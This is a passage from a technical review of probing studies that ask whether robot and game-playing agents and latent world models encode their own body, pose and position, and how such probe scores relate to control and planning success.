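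The researchers probed each policy for the size and mass of the cube or block, the strength of gravity, and the length of the simulation's time step. These are properties of the object and the simulated world, not of the hand. The probe, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, predicted whether a parameter was above or below its average. The researchers tested it on simulations with newly drawn values.

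At the start of an episode, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it quickly rose to over 80% for some parameters. Accuracy was consistently higher for cube size, at over 80%, than for cube mass, at 50 to 60%. The researchers suggest that size affects how hard it is to turn a face of the cube more than mass does. The block policy held more information about mass than the Rubik's cube policy did, perhaps because it tossed the block around and had to control its force more carefully.

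The rise in accuracy shows that the information arrived during the episode, but not that the policy had to remember it. The fingers are further apart when gripping a large cube than a small one, so a single observation in mid-grip may reveal much of the cube's size. Probing the current observation and an untrained LSTM would show how much of the accuracy depends on memory and how much on training.

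In a second test, the probe divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins. Guessing among eight bins leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty in the probe's predictions fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and eventually levelled off near 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely bins, or about 9 mm of the 17 or 18 mm range. The OpenAI team concludes that the policies store only as much information as they need to act optimally. This seems too strong to me, because the team trained this probe only on data from 4.8 seconds into each episode, and it may have missed information that the network held later in a different form.

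Probes identified block size more accurately in policies trained in more varied simulations, from 68% for the least varied training to 83% for the most varied. This fits the idea that a policy learns to identify its circumstances when they keep changing. But training time also rose, from 0.64 days to almost 14, so variety may not be the only cause.

### Adapting to a broken joint

The OpenAI team tested one property of the hand itself through behaviour rather than with a probe. In simulated trials of up to 50 cube flips, they disabled a random joint, either from the start or partway through. When a joint was disabled partway through, the chance of failure jumped and then gradually fell. They conclude that the policy learned about its limitation. The network's weights were fixed, so anything it learned had to be in its recurrent state.

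The falling failure rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because trials with the worst damage end first. Suppose half of the broken joints are important and cause a 20% chance of failure on every flip, while the other half cause only a 2% chance. The average failure rate on the first flip is 11%. After ten flips, most of the trials with an important broken joint have ended, and the failure rate among the remaining trials is

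$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^{10} \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.98^{10} \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.8^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.98^{10}} \approx 4\%.$$

The rate has fallen by more than half although the policy has learned nothing.

The time taken per flip is better evidence, because the researchers avoided this selection effect by measuring time only in trials that reached all 50 flips. With a joint broken from the start, the hand kept getting faster throughout the 50 flips, while an intact hand made most of its improvement in the first few. The longer adjustment suggests that the policy was adapting to the damage as well as to the cube. Researchers could test whether it had identified the broken joint by training a probe to predict which joint was disabled. They could also erase the recurrent state after the policy had adapted and see whether it had to adapt again. The team did this with an intact hand,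 and the flips became slower for a while.

*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) comes closer to a probe for body properties. It describes recurrent policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot, and reports that a decoder could extract information about disturbances in the dynamics from the policies' memory. The dynamics of walking depend on the robot's body as well as the ground. The paper leaves open how large a disturbance has to be before a network accounts for it instead of being robust to it. This matters for probing because a policy with a cautious gait that works under any load does not need to estimate the load.

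### Body properties built in by design

A policy can also encode body properties because its designers trained it to. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, did this for a four-legged robot using a method called rapid motor adaptation. In simulation, they described the robot's situation with 17 numbers, $e_t$. Three give the mass and its position on the robot, 12 give the strength of the motors, and the other two give ground friction and local terrain height. An encoder $\mu$ compresses the 17 numbers into eight, which the policy receives along with the robot's current state $x_t$ and its previous action:

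$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t).$$

A real robot has no access to $e_t$, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate $z_t$ from the last half-second of states and actions, using the true $z_t$ from the simulator as the target.

In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the estimated vector, 76.2% with the true one, and 52.1% without the adaptation network. This is good evidence that the policy uses the vector. But a probe that recovered payload or motor strength from $z_t$ would only confirm that the design worked, because the researchers put that information there.

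A probe could also fail on this vector even if the method worked perfectly. In a simplified model, a robot of mass $m$ whose motors have relative strength $s$ responds to a commanded upward force $F$ with the acceleration

$$a = \frac{sF}{m} - g.$$

A 12 kg robot with motors at normal strength and a 13.2 kg robot with motors at 110% accelerate identically, because $s/m$ is the same. The policy needs only this ratio, so a probe for mass alone may do badly. More generally, Kumar and colleagues point out that some parameters can change together without any visible effect, and that the vector only has to lead to the right action. When they estimated all 17 numbers directly instead, the robot succeeded in only 56.5% of trials.

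The researchers also tried giving the recent history directly to a single policy, without a separate vector. That policy walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation. A payload probe on such a policy would still be more informative, because its training includes no target for the payload.

The built-in approach is still in use. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) trains an adaptation network for a four-legged robot to reproduce a vector computed from information available only in the simulator. One version of the policy also receives the true payload force as an observation, so finding the payload in its activations would be even less surprising.

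### Probes of recent robot policies

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They differ in how they take in the body's pose. According to *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), π0.5 takes joint readings as text in the prompt, OpenVLA-OFT takes them as continuous values in the language model's input sequence, and GR00T N1 sends them directly to the part of the network that produces actions. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists several others, including RDT-1B and TriVLA, that process body readings with a small network.

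Probes of these models have mostly targeted something other than the robot's own state. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) probes all 33 hidden layers of OpenVLA's language model, mostly for relations between objects, such as whether one is on top of another. The target closest to the robot's own state is whether it has grasped a given object, but a camera image of the gripper may be enough to determine that.

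*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) applies linear probes to π0.5 to monitor its progress on a task. The model's inputs include body readings, and an arm's position often indicates how far a familiar movement has gone, so a progress probe might be detecting pose rather than progress. This could matter in practice because *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* cites evidence that a policy can rely so heavily on body readings that it continues as if it were completing a task even when the images show that it has failed. Comparing the probe with one trained only on joint readings would show how much information about progress the model's activations add to those readings.

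How researchers collect activations also affects what a probe can find. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that Grant and colleagues studied five VLAs and found that averaging activations over all input positions destroyed information needed for action, even when the averages allowed good reconstruction. A pose probe that failed on averaged activations might succeed on those from a single position.

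Models that receive no joint readings are better candidates for finding a learned representation of pose. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) compares versions of a model with and without joint angles as input. Adding them raised the success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points from 88.7% in the easier test setting, and by at most 1.3 points from 87.4% in the harder one. The paper's explanation is that several camera views already show the arm's configuration. If so, the model can get the pose from images, but its success rate doesn't show whether it computes anything like joint angles.

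*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes a direct test for agents that receive images. With the network frozen, one linear probe predicts the body's current proprioceptive state from the network's representation of the image, and another predicts the next state from a representation that also includes the action. Because the images show the body, such probes also need a comparison with ordinary image features. In a robot-arm experiment in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), the error for the gripper's position was 34 mm with a latent representation trained on the task and 29 mm with features from a general-purpose image classifier.

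## The agent's own position and pose in latent world models

A planner can use a world model, which predicts the results of actions, to test movements before the agent makes them. These predictions depend on where the agent is, since a command to move forward has a different result in the middle of a room than against a wall. Latent world models keep such facts in a latent state, a compact vector that replaces the camera image. The models compared below receive only images, without the joint-sensor readings that many motor-control policies get, so any pose information in their latent states must come from pixels. Finding pose information there is more surprising for some training methods than for others.

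### Dreamer: a latent state that has to redraw the image

Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a recurrent state-space model. Its latent state has a deterministic part $h_t$, which is an ordinary recurrent state, and a stochastic part $z_t$, a random sample that stands for whatever the past leaves open:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{deterministic part:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
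\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat o_t \sim p(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The prior is the model's estimate of the present before the current image $o_t$ arrives, and the posterior is the estimate afterwards. In simplified form, training minimises

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big).
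$$

The reconstruction term $-\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ is large when the decoder's image is wrong, and the reward term is large when the prediction of the reward $r_t$ is wrong. The KL divergence measures how much the image changed the estimate. If the prior gives a 50% chance that a door is open and the image shows that it is, the divergence is 1 bit, compared with 0.15 bits if the prior gives 90%. After training, the model can run without images by sampling from the prior, and Dreamer trains its policy on these imagined sequences.

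Reading the agent's position from such a model is not very surprising. The decoder has only $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input, so if they did not contain the position, it would draw the agent in the wrong place and the loss would rise. The image therefore serves as a label for everything visible in it, but a weaker one for small objects. If the decoder misplaces an agent that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, the error affects at most 18 of 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%, so a model could fail to encode a small agent's position with little increase in loss. The pixel-prediction encoder for Atari *Boxing* showed a similar pattern, with higher scores for the large boxer than for the small clock.

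A probe fitted to $h_t$ alone would be more informative. This deterministic part depends only on earlier images and actions, so if the probe could recover the agent's position at time $t$, that would mean the model had predicted where the agent would be. The natural baseline is the agent's position in the previous image.

### Predicting the next latent state instead of the image

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) have no image decoder in training. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe one with about 15 million parameters. An encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next image's numbers from the current ones and the action:

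$$
z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 .
$$

This loss alone has a useless solution, known as collapse. If the encoder turns every image into the same vector, the predictor is always right and the latent state contains nothing. LeWorldModel prevents this with a second term:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T\big(Z u^{(m)}\big).
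$$

Here $Z$ is a batch of latent states and each $u^{(m)}$ is a random direction. $T$ measures how far the latent states, projected onto one of these directions, depart from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder maps every input to the same point, so the projections are far from a bell curve. LeWorldModel uses 1,024 directions at a time.

Two other models appear in most of the comparisons. PLDM also trains its encoder and predictor together, but its loss has seven terms, including one that requires each latent number to vary across images. DINO-WM avoids collapse by training only the predictor. Its encoder is DINOv2, an image network already trained on about 124 million pictures.

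These losses don't include the agent's pose as a target, but there is some reason to expect the latent state to encode it. The term against collapse requires the latent state to vary, and the prediction loss favours variation that the action helps to predict. The agent's position is both variable and predictable, unlike a fixed wall, which doesn't vary, or random background flicker, which can't be predicted. Encoding the pose also doesn't seem to require a reconstruction loss. When Maes and colleagues added one, planning success on a block-pushing task fell from 96% to 86%, which they attribute to the model encoding visual detail irrelevant to control.

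### What the 2026 probes found

Most of the probes use two simulated environments. In TwoRoom, the agent is a red dot that moves between two rooms through a door. In OGBench-Cube, it is a robot arm that picks up a cube with the gripper at its end, called the end-effector.

Two newer models change what the encoder learns. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bell-curve term with a small network trained to recover the action from the difference $z_{t+1} - z_t$. PSG-JEPA, from *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), keeps LeWorldModel's loss and adds two training targets: the robot's measured state, predicted from each latent, and the change in its joint angles, predicted from each pair of latents. The table gives the correlation r for linear probes on a single latent state. All columns except the first are for OGBench-Cube.

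| Probed by | Model | Agent position, TwoRoom | End-effector position | Joint positions | Joint velocities | End-effector yaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes and colleagues | DINO-WM | 0.824 | 0.996 | 0.808 | 0.763 | 0.828 |
| | PLDM | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.695 | 0.115 | 0.056 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.706 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PLDM | 0.960 | 0.988 | 0.595 | 0.269 | 0.791 |
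| | LeWorldModel | 0.950 | 0.739 | 0.470 | 0.054 | −0.037 |
| | Delta-JEPA | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.674 | 0.273 | −0.074 |
| Yan and colleagues | LeWorldModel | – | – | 0.71 | – | at most 0.11 |
| | PSG-JEPA | – | 1.00 | 0.83 | – | 0.94 |

Linear probes usually recover the position of the agent or its gripper. They recover joint angles less well, and in LeWorldModel they recover almost nothing about yaw, the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis. PSG-JEPA's encoder, unlike the others, was trained on labels for these variables, so its probe scores confirm that the training worked. The same applies to the four-legged robot whose designers put payload and motor strength into a vector.

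LeWorldModel seems to leave out the gripper's rotation because of its training objective. Maes and colleagues found that all three of their models struggled with the cube's orientation, and they suggest that fine rotation is hard to encode in a compact latent space whatever the training. But PSG-JEPA uses the same encoder design as LeWorldModel and reaches 0.94 for the gripper's yaw, so the images contained the gripper's rotation and the encoder could represent it. Consistent with LeWorldModel leaving out the rotation, a decoder that Maes and colleagues use only for inspection draws the general scene correctly from the model's predictions but often gets the gripper's angle wrong.

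The latent states don't encode the agent's position more accurately than that of other objects. In LeWorldModel, the cube's position has an r of 0.997, slightly above the gripper's 0.991. The training objective can change this. On Push-T, where the agent is a dot that pushes a T-shaped block, Delta-JEPA scored 0.998 for the agent and 0.929 for the block, while Zhang and colleagues' copy of LeWorldModel scored 0.991 and 0.979. A plausible reason is that Delta-JEPA trains its encoder to reveal the action, which encourages it to track the object the action moves directly.

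The studies report different scores for the same models. LeWorldModel scores 0.991 for end-effector position in one and 0.739 in another, and PLDM scores 0.056 and 0.791 for yaw. Maes and colleagues trained for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, and Zhang and colleagues for 50. After a search over settings, Maes and colleagues also gave zero weight to the PLDM term that recovers actions from pairs of latents, although that term might have helped with yaw. The probe's setup also affects the scores. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, the reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, logged position scores of 0.93 to 0.95 for one encoder during training and 0.99 for another. Applying the same probe procedure to both encoders on the same frames shrank the gap to 0.0006.

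Some probes also have large errors despite a high correlation. For the agent's location on Push-T, the linear probe of DINO-WM has an r of 0.977, just above LeWorldModel's 0.974, but its mean squared error is 1.888, compared with 0.052 for LeWorldModel. Probes that fail completely in this study have errors close to 1, so the variables appear to have a variance of about 1. If so, the DINO-WM probe has an R² of about −0.9, meaning it does worse than always predicting the average position.

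None of the three papers probes an untrained encoder for comparison. In TwoRoom, little changes from frame to frame except the dot's position, so a probe of an untrained encoder might score well too.

### Velocity needs more than one frame

A still image of an arm, like a single frame of *Pong*, doesn't show which way the arm is moving. LeWorldModel's encoder receives one image at a time, so its latent state can't contain more about velocity than the image does. If the arm passes through a given pose equally often in both directions, the best estimate of its velocity from that pose is zero. This explains the scores of about 0.1 for LeWorldModel and PLDM in the first study.

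DINO-WM's 0.763 is harder to explain. Maes and colleagues credit the richer visual knowledge of its pretrained encoder, but a still image does not show the direction of movement, however much the encoder knows. The score may come from the data, since a scripted controller moved the arm and an open gripper above the cube was probably on its way down. It may also come from the split between training and test frames, which the paper does not describe. If neighbouring frames fell on both sides, the probe could have copied the velocity from them. Yan and colleagues kept whole episodes together, and their nonlinear probe on DINOv2 features reached only 0.50 for yaw, compared with 0.917 for DINO-WM in the first study. The two studies may have used the DINOv2 features differently, so this gap is a reason to suspect the split but does not prove that it raised the scores.

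Two frames show movement, but a probe may still find it hard to read. Suppose a joint angle has a variance of 400 square degrees and a probe's squared error is 4, for an R² of 0.99. Between two frames the joint typically moves by 2°, a variance of 4. If the errors in the two frames are independent, subtracting one reading from the other gives an error variance of 8, twice the variance of the movement itself. The best linear estimate then explains only

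$$
\frac{4}{4+8} \approx 33\%
$$

of the movement, even though the probe reads the angle almost perfectly from each frame.

Zhang and colleagues' TwoRoom scores show this kind of loss. For their copy of LeWorldModel, r was 0.950 for the agent's position but 0.765 for its change of position, read from the difference between two latents. Delta-JEPA scored 0.998 and 0.992, respectively. Its training target is close to the change of position being probed, because displacement in TwoRoom is the agent's speed times the sum of its actions.

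On OGBench-Cube, a linear probe for the change in joint positions scored 0.355 for LeWorldModel and 0.686 for Delta-JEPA when given the difference between two latents. Yan and colleagues gave their probe both latents instead, so it could also use the starting pose, which is lost in the difference. With PSG-JEPA, which was trained on changes in joint angle, their probe scored 0.75 for joint velocity. It scored 0.69 for gripper velocity, which was not itself a training target, compared with 0.44 for LeWorldModel.

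A world model may capture velocity even if a probe predicts it poorly from a single latent. On OGBench-Cube, LeWorldModel's predictor receives three consecutive latents and can compare them. In Dreamer, the deterministic part of the latent state carries information from earlier frames, so even a single state can hold velocity.

### How a planner uses the latent state

LeWorldModel can control an agent without a trained policy. The user supplies an image of the goal, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that image in latent space. For a sequence of $H$ actions, the cost is

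$$
C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2, \qquad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g).
$$

The planner samples 300 action sequences at random, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, and samples the next 300 around those. After 10 to 30 rounds, it carries out the resulting 25-step plan and then plans again from the new image.

The planner uses only distances between latent states and never extracts the agent's position. These distances can be misleading even if a probe reads position perfectly. For example, a latent state might consist of two numbers, the agent's position and ten times some irrelevant quantity, with the goal at (5, 0). One plan brings the agent to position 5 but changes the irrelevant quantity by 1, so it ends at (5, 10), a squared distance of 100 from the goal. Another leaves the agent at position 0 and ends at (0, 0), a squared distance of 25. The planner picks the second plan, even though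 the agent doesn't move.

A latent space that perfectly copied the agent's coordinates would also be flawed, because its distances would run straight through the wall and a planner could prefer pressing against the wall to taking the door. In the reproduction, one TwoRoom encoder placed positions in different rooms 1.79 times as far apart as positions in the same room at equal physical distance, so its latent space partly reflected the wall. In a preregistered test with one model, the planner reached 79.1% of goals in the same room and 40.0% of equally distant goals in the other room. With a corrected model the figures were 14.5% and 20.9%, so it is unclear whether walls are a particular problem for this method.

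### Equal probe scores and unequal planning in TwoRoom

TwoRoom is the clearest case of a good probe score without correspondingly good control. LeWorldModel and PLDM tie on the linear probe for position, at 0.996, while DINO-WM scores 0.824. Yet LeWorldModel plans worst of the three, reaching about 87% of goals compared with 97–100% for the other methods. Maes and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the predictor or the planning procedure rather than from missing information about position. They also suggest that TwoRoom is too simple for the bell-curve term, which pushes the latent state to vary in 192 directions when very little in the scene varies.

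Zhang and colleagues found a possible fault in LeWorldModel's predictor. They held the starting frames fixed, changed only the action, and compared the predicted latents. Delta-JEPA's predictions moved in a distinct direction for each action, while LeWorldModel's largely overlapped. If the predictor hardly distinguishes between actions, a planner can't choose well among them, even if the encoder represents the agent's position clearly.

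The reproduction more clearly separates the encoder's performance from the predictor's, though it has a single author and uses one random seed. In three of its four training runs, a data-loading error passed on only one action in every five. The predictor had to predict five steps of movement from that one action and never became accurate. Correcting this and two other preprocessing differences cut the prediction loss on held-out data by a factor of 36. The position probe scored 0.9977 before the corrections and 0.9971 after. The dot is visible whichever actions the predictor receives, so the encoder's probe score did not reveal that the predictor had failed.

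The author then compared three trained models as planners. In the table, a one-step error of 1 is the error from predicting that nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 steps ahead | Goal 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, before corrections | 0.829 | 78% | 54% |
| Released LeWorldModel | 0.410 | 84% | 12% |
| Reproduction, corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% |

For near goals, the models that predicted better also planned better, although with 50 episodes per model the differences in success could be due to chance. For distant goals, the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. The other two tended to overshoot and ended further from the goal, on average, than an agent acting at random. The least accurate model also received one frame of context while the others received three, so prediction accuracy may not be the cause. Position was easy to read from every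 encoder the reproduction trained, so the position probe could not have predicted how the models ranked for near or distant goals.

The choice of goals affects success at least as much as the choice of model. The released LeWorldModel succeeds in 84% of episodes when the goal is 25 steps ahead and it has 50 steps to reach it, but in 14% when the goal is 100 steps ahead and it has 150 steps. The reproduction quotes the longer settings from LeWorldModel's appendix and finds that only the shorter ones, from the released code, match the published result. Another version of the appendix gives the shorter settings, which may be a correction.

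An earlier mistake in the reproduction shows that a probe score holds only for the kind of images in the probe's test set. For three training runs, the planner did worse than random actions while a position probe scored 0.99 throughout. The cause was a 32 by 32 pixel test version of TwoRoom, built to save computing time. Its images looked almost the same to a person, but in latent space they lay about 25 times as far from the training images as the training images lay from each other. The probe's test used real frames, so it didn't include the faulty ones. The planner didn't have a good latent state, so this episode doesn't show that a planner can fail with one.

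Probes and planners also differ in their sensitivity to scale. The reproduction's linear probe rescales its inputs before fitting, so stretching one direction of the latent space has no effect on its score, but it does change the distances the planner minimises. In one model, a tiny adjustment to a layer that sets this scale changed the prediction loss by less than 2% but altered the outcome of 7 of 50 planning episodes.

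### Four models on four tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained four models themselves and measured probe scores and planning success for each, which allows a broader comparison. One model, Sub-JEPA, is a variant of LeWorldModel that applies the bell-curve term to parts of the latent space separately. In Reacher, the agent is a two-jointed arm. Each cell gives the linear r for the agent's own state, followed by planning success.

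| Task and variable | PLDM | LeWorldModel | Sub-JEPA | Delta-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, agent position | 0.960, 94% | 0.950, 75% | 0.907, 91% | 0.998, 100% |
| Push-T, agent position | 0.996, 76% | 0.991, 85% | 0.955, 64% | 0.998, 89% |
| Reacher, joint positions | 0.879, 64% | 0.586, 80% | 0.446, 81% | 0.537, 81% |
| OGBench-Cube, end-effector position | 0.988, 57% | 0.739, 64% | 0.909, 63% | 0.997, 79% |

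Delta-JEPA has both the highest probe score and the highest success rate on three of the four tasks. On Push-T, Sub-JEPA has the lowest of both. This is some evidence that higher probe scores accompany higher success rates. In the original LeWorldModel study, PLDM likewise had the lowest r for the agent's position and the lowest success rate on Push-T.

In Reacher, by contrast, joint positions are by far the easiest to read from PLDM, with either a linear or a nonlinear probe, yet PLDM plans worst by about 16 points. This is striking because Zhang and colleagues follow LeWorldModel's evaluation, in which success means matching the joints to a target configuration. Similarly, the I-maze agents that navigated better had positions that were harder to decode.

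OGBench-Cube gives a similar result for the lower-scoring models. LeWorldModel has the lowest r for the gripper's position but plans slightly better than PLDM, whose r is almost perfect. Among the models other than Delta-JEPA, the one with the best probe score is the best planner only in TwoRoom.

### Training a model to encode its body

PSG-JEPA offers a more direct test, because Yan and colleagues deliberately changed how readable the robot's state was. Unlike LeWorldModel's planner, theirs is a small network that receives the current and goal latents and learns which action to take, so it might benefit from readable information much as a probe does.

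After five epochs of planner training, PSG-JEPA succeeded in 95.0% of OGBench-Cube episodes and LeWorldModel in 80.7%. LeWorldModel reached 89.7% after 100 epochs. When both learned to control a real two-armed robot, PSG-JEPA averaged 79.3% success and LeWorldModel 60.0%. These results fit the idea that a more readable body state helps control.

The separate contributions of the two training targets tell a different story, however.

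| Training targets | Robot state, mean r | Change between frames, mean r | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (LeWorldModel) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 80.7% |
| Robot state only | 0.93 | 0.72 | 81.3% |
| Change in joint angles only | 0.69 | 0.67 | 93.3% |
| Both (PSG-JEPA) | 0.94 | 0.75 | 95.0% |

Training on the robot's state made that state much easier to read but hardly improved planning. Nearly all of the improvement in planning came from training on changes in joint angles, which left the state about as hard to read. The probes for change don't explain this either, since the model trained only on robot state scores higher on them but plans 12 points worse. Perhaps the averages mix changes that matter for planning with others that don't. Yan and colleagues report variation over three repetitions of planner training, which doesn't include differences that might arise from retraining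 the encoders.

The pattern was less clear when the encoders were trained further as part of a policy for ten simulated manipulation tasks. Each target alone raised the success rate from 77.7% to about 80%, and both together raised it to 85.3%. Readable pose may help some kinds of control more than others, or the two targets may complement each other in a way the probes don't measure.

### Success can hide poor choices

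In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found that planning success is itself an imperfect measure of a world model. They tested DINO-WM and a related model, JEPA-WM, both of which use the frozen DINOv2 encoder. They carried out the action sequences that the planner had considered, including those it rejected, and compared the model's ranking of them with the actual outcomes.

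In PointMaze, where the agent is a ball in a maze, JEPA-WM reached the goal in 91% of episodes. But at the end of a full search, its top-ranked action sequence succeeded only 75.7% of the time, about the same as one picked at random from the final candidates (76.9%), because the search had already discarded most of the bad sequences. Replanning from new images corrected many of the remaining errors.

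The ranking mattered more when the search was much smaller. The first-ranked sequence succeeded in 56.2% of episodes and a random one in 34.0%, although 90.3% of episodes had at least one successful sequence among the final candidates. The model's ranking was better than chance but often failed to put a successful sequence first.

To find the source of the errors, Zhang and Li used a measure called normalised regret:

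$$
\text{NR} = \frac{\sum_i \big(J_i(\hat c_i) - J_i^{*}\big)}{\sum_i \big(\bar J_i - J_i^{*}\big)}.
$$

In episode $i$, $J_i(\hat c_i)$ is how far from the goal the top-ranked sequence actually ends, $J_i^{*}$ is the distance for the best sequence, and $\bar J_i$ is the average distance. If three sequences end 2, 4 and 9 units from the goal and the model picks the one that ends at 4, the regret is $(4-2)/(5-2) \approx 0.67$. Always picking the best sequence gives 0, and picking at random gives 1 on average.

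They then replaced the predicted latents with encodings of the images the agent actually reached, which is what a perfect predictor would output. On PointMaze, JEPA-WM's regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so distances between real encodings ranked the sequences almost perfectly and nearly all the error came from the predictor. On Push-T, regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so the distance would be a poor guide to success even with perfect predictions.

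A position probe on encoded images cannot detect either fault. On PointMaze the error arises after encoding, so the probe would have to read the agent's position from the predicted latents and compare it with where the agent actually ends up. On Push-T the fault is in how heavily the agent's position counts in the latent distance relative to everything else in the image, which a position probe does not measure.

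## Tests of whether the network uses what can be decoded

A probe's score can't show whether an agent uses what the probe decodes, so researchers change the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

### A probe can read one copy while the policy reads another

A hypothetical agent in a corridor of ten cells has to turn through a door at cell 6. Two units in its recurrent state track its position. Unit 1 equals the cell number exactly. Unit 2 is 0.3 too high half the time and 0.3 too low the other half. The policy doesn't use unit 1. The agent turns when unit 2 is between 5.6 and 6.4, which happens only at the door.

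Unit 1 always equals the cell number, so a linear probe for the cell number gives unit 1 a weight of 1 and unit 2 a weight of 0, and has an R² of 1. At the door, the activations might be (6, 5.7). If a researcher erases the probe's direction by fixing unit 1 at its average value, 5.5, those activations become (5.5, 5.7). The probe now outputs 5.5 wherever the agent is, but the agent still turns at the door.

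The perfect probe score might have suggested that the agent uses unit 1, which is false. The failed erasure might suggest that the agent doesn't use its position at all, which is also false. A new probe fitted after the erasure would switch to unit 2 and recover position with an R² of

$$\frac{8.25}{8.25 + 0.09} \approx 0.99,$$

where 8.25 is the variance of the cell numbers and 0.09 is the variance of unit 2's error. An erasure therefore tests whether the agent needs a variable only if a refitted probe can no longer find it. Fixing unit 2 at 5.5 as well would make the agent walk past the door.

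### Erasing, adding and swapping

Let $h$ be the activations and $v$ a direction of length 1 that a probe associates with "I carry the flag". The three usual edits are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{erasing:}\quad & h' = h - (v^\top h - m)\,v \\
\text{adding:}\quad & h' = h + \alpha v \\
\text{swapping:}\quad & h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $m$ is the average of $v^\top h$, $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit, and $A$ and $B$ are two different moments of play.

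If the agent uses the variable, each edit should change its behavior in a specific way. After an erasure, the agent should behave the same way with and without the flag. A drop in its score is weaker evidence, since almost any damage to the network could cause one. Adding the direction should make an agent without the flag return to its own base, as if it were carrying the flag. Swapping in the value from a moment when the agent carried the flag should have the same effect, and this edit uses a value that the network actually produces. None of the edits should change behavior unrelated to the flag, such as avoiding walls.

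Researchers can also swap a whole layer's activations between two moments, instead of just one direction. This requires no probe, but it transfers every other difference between the moments along with the flag.

The network may also undo an edit. If the flag icon is still on the screen, the next observation can restore the information the researcher erased. Unedited layers can also restore it within a single step, as may have happened in the single-layer swaps on the grid-walking language model. A failed edit is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, unless the researcher has blocked both routes.

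### Decoding an agent's future path in Sokoban

The most complete experiment of this kind on a game-playing agent concerns the agent's future path, which is also a self-variable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable.

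The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate world model to plan with. It has three recurrent layers, each updated three times before every move. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board. The agent sees the whole board, so its input includes its present position but not its future path.

Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after each episode ended.

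The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes in other levels. A 1x1 probe receives the activations for one square, and a 3x3 probe also receives those for the surrounding squares. For comparison, they trained both kinds of probe on the raw observation, which describes the contents of each square with seven numbers. Most squares have the label "never", so they used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five labels with equal weight. The table gives averages calculated from their scores for the individual labels.

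| Input to the probe | Agent's steps, 1x1 | Agent's steps, 3x3 | Box pushes, 1x1 | Box pushes, 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Adding the neighbouring squares to the input helps the raw-observation probe much more than it helps the probes of the agent. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores its plan for a square in the activations for that square. Other probes used a whole layer to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, but did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw observation. The network therefore seems to store its future path as a direction for each square rather than as a list of moves.

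The raw-observation baseline is a weak comparison here because a 1x1 probe of the observation uses only what is on one square, while the agent's activations for that square can draw on the whole board. The scores show that the agent has combined information from across the board, but not how much of that an untrained network of the same design would do. Repeating the probes during training gives a partial answer, since most of the improvement came early in the first 50 million of 250 million training steps.

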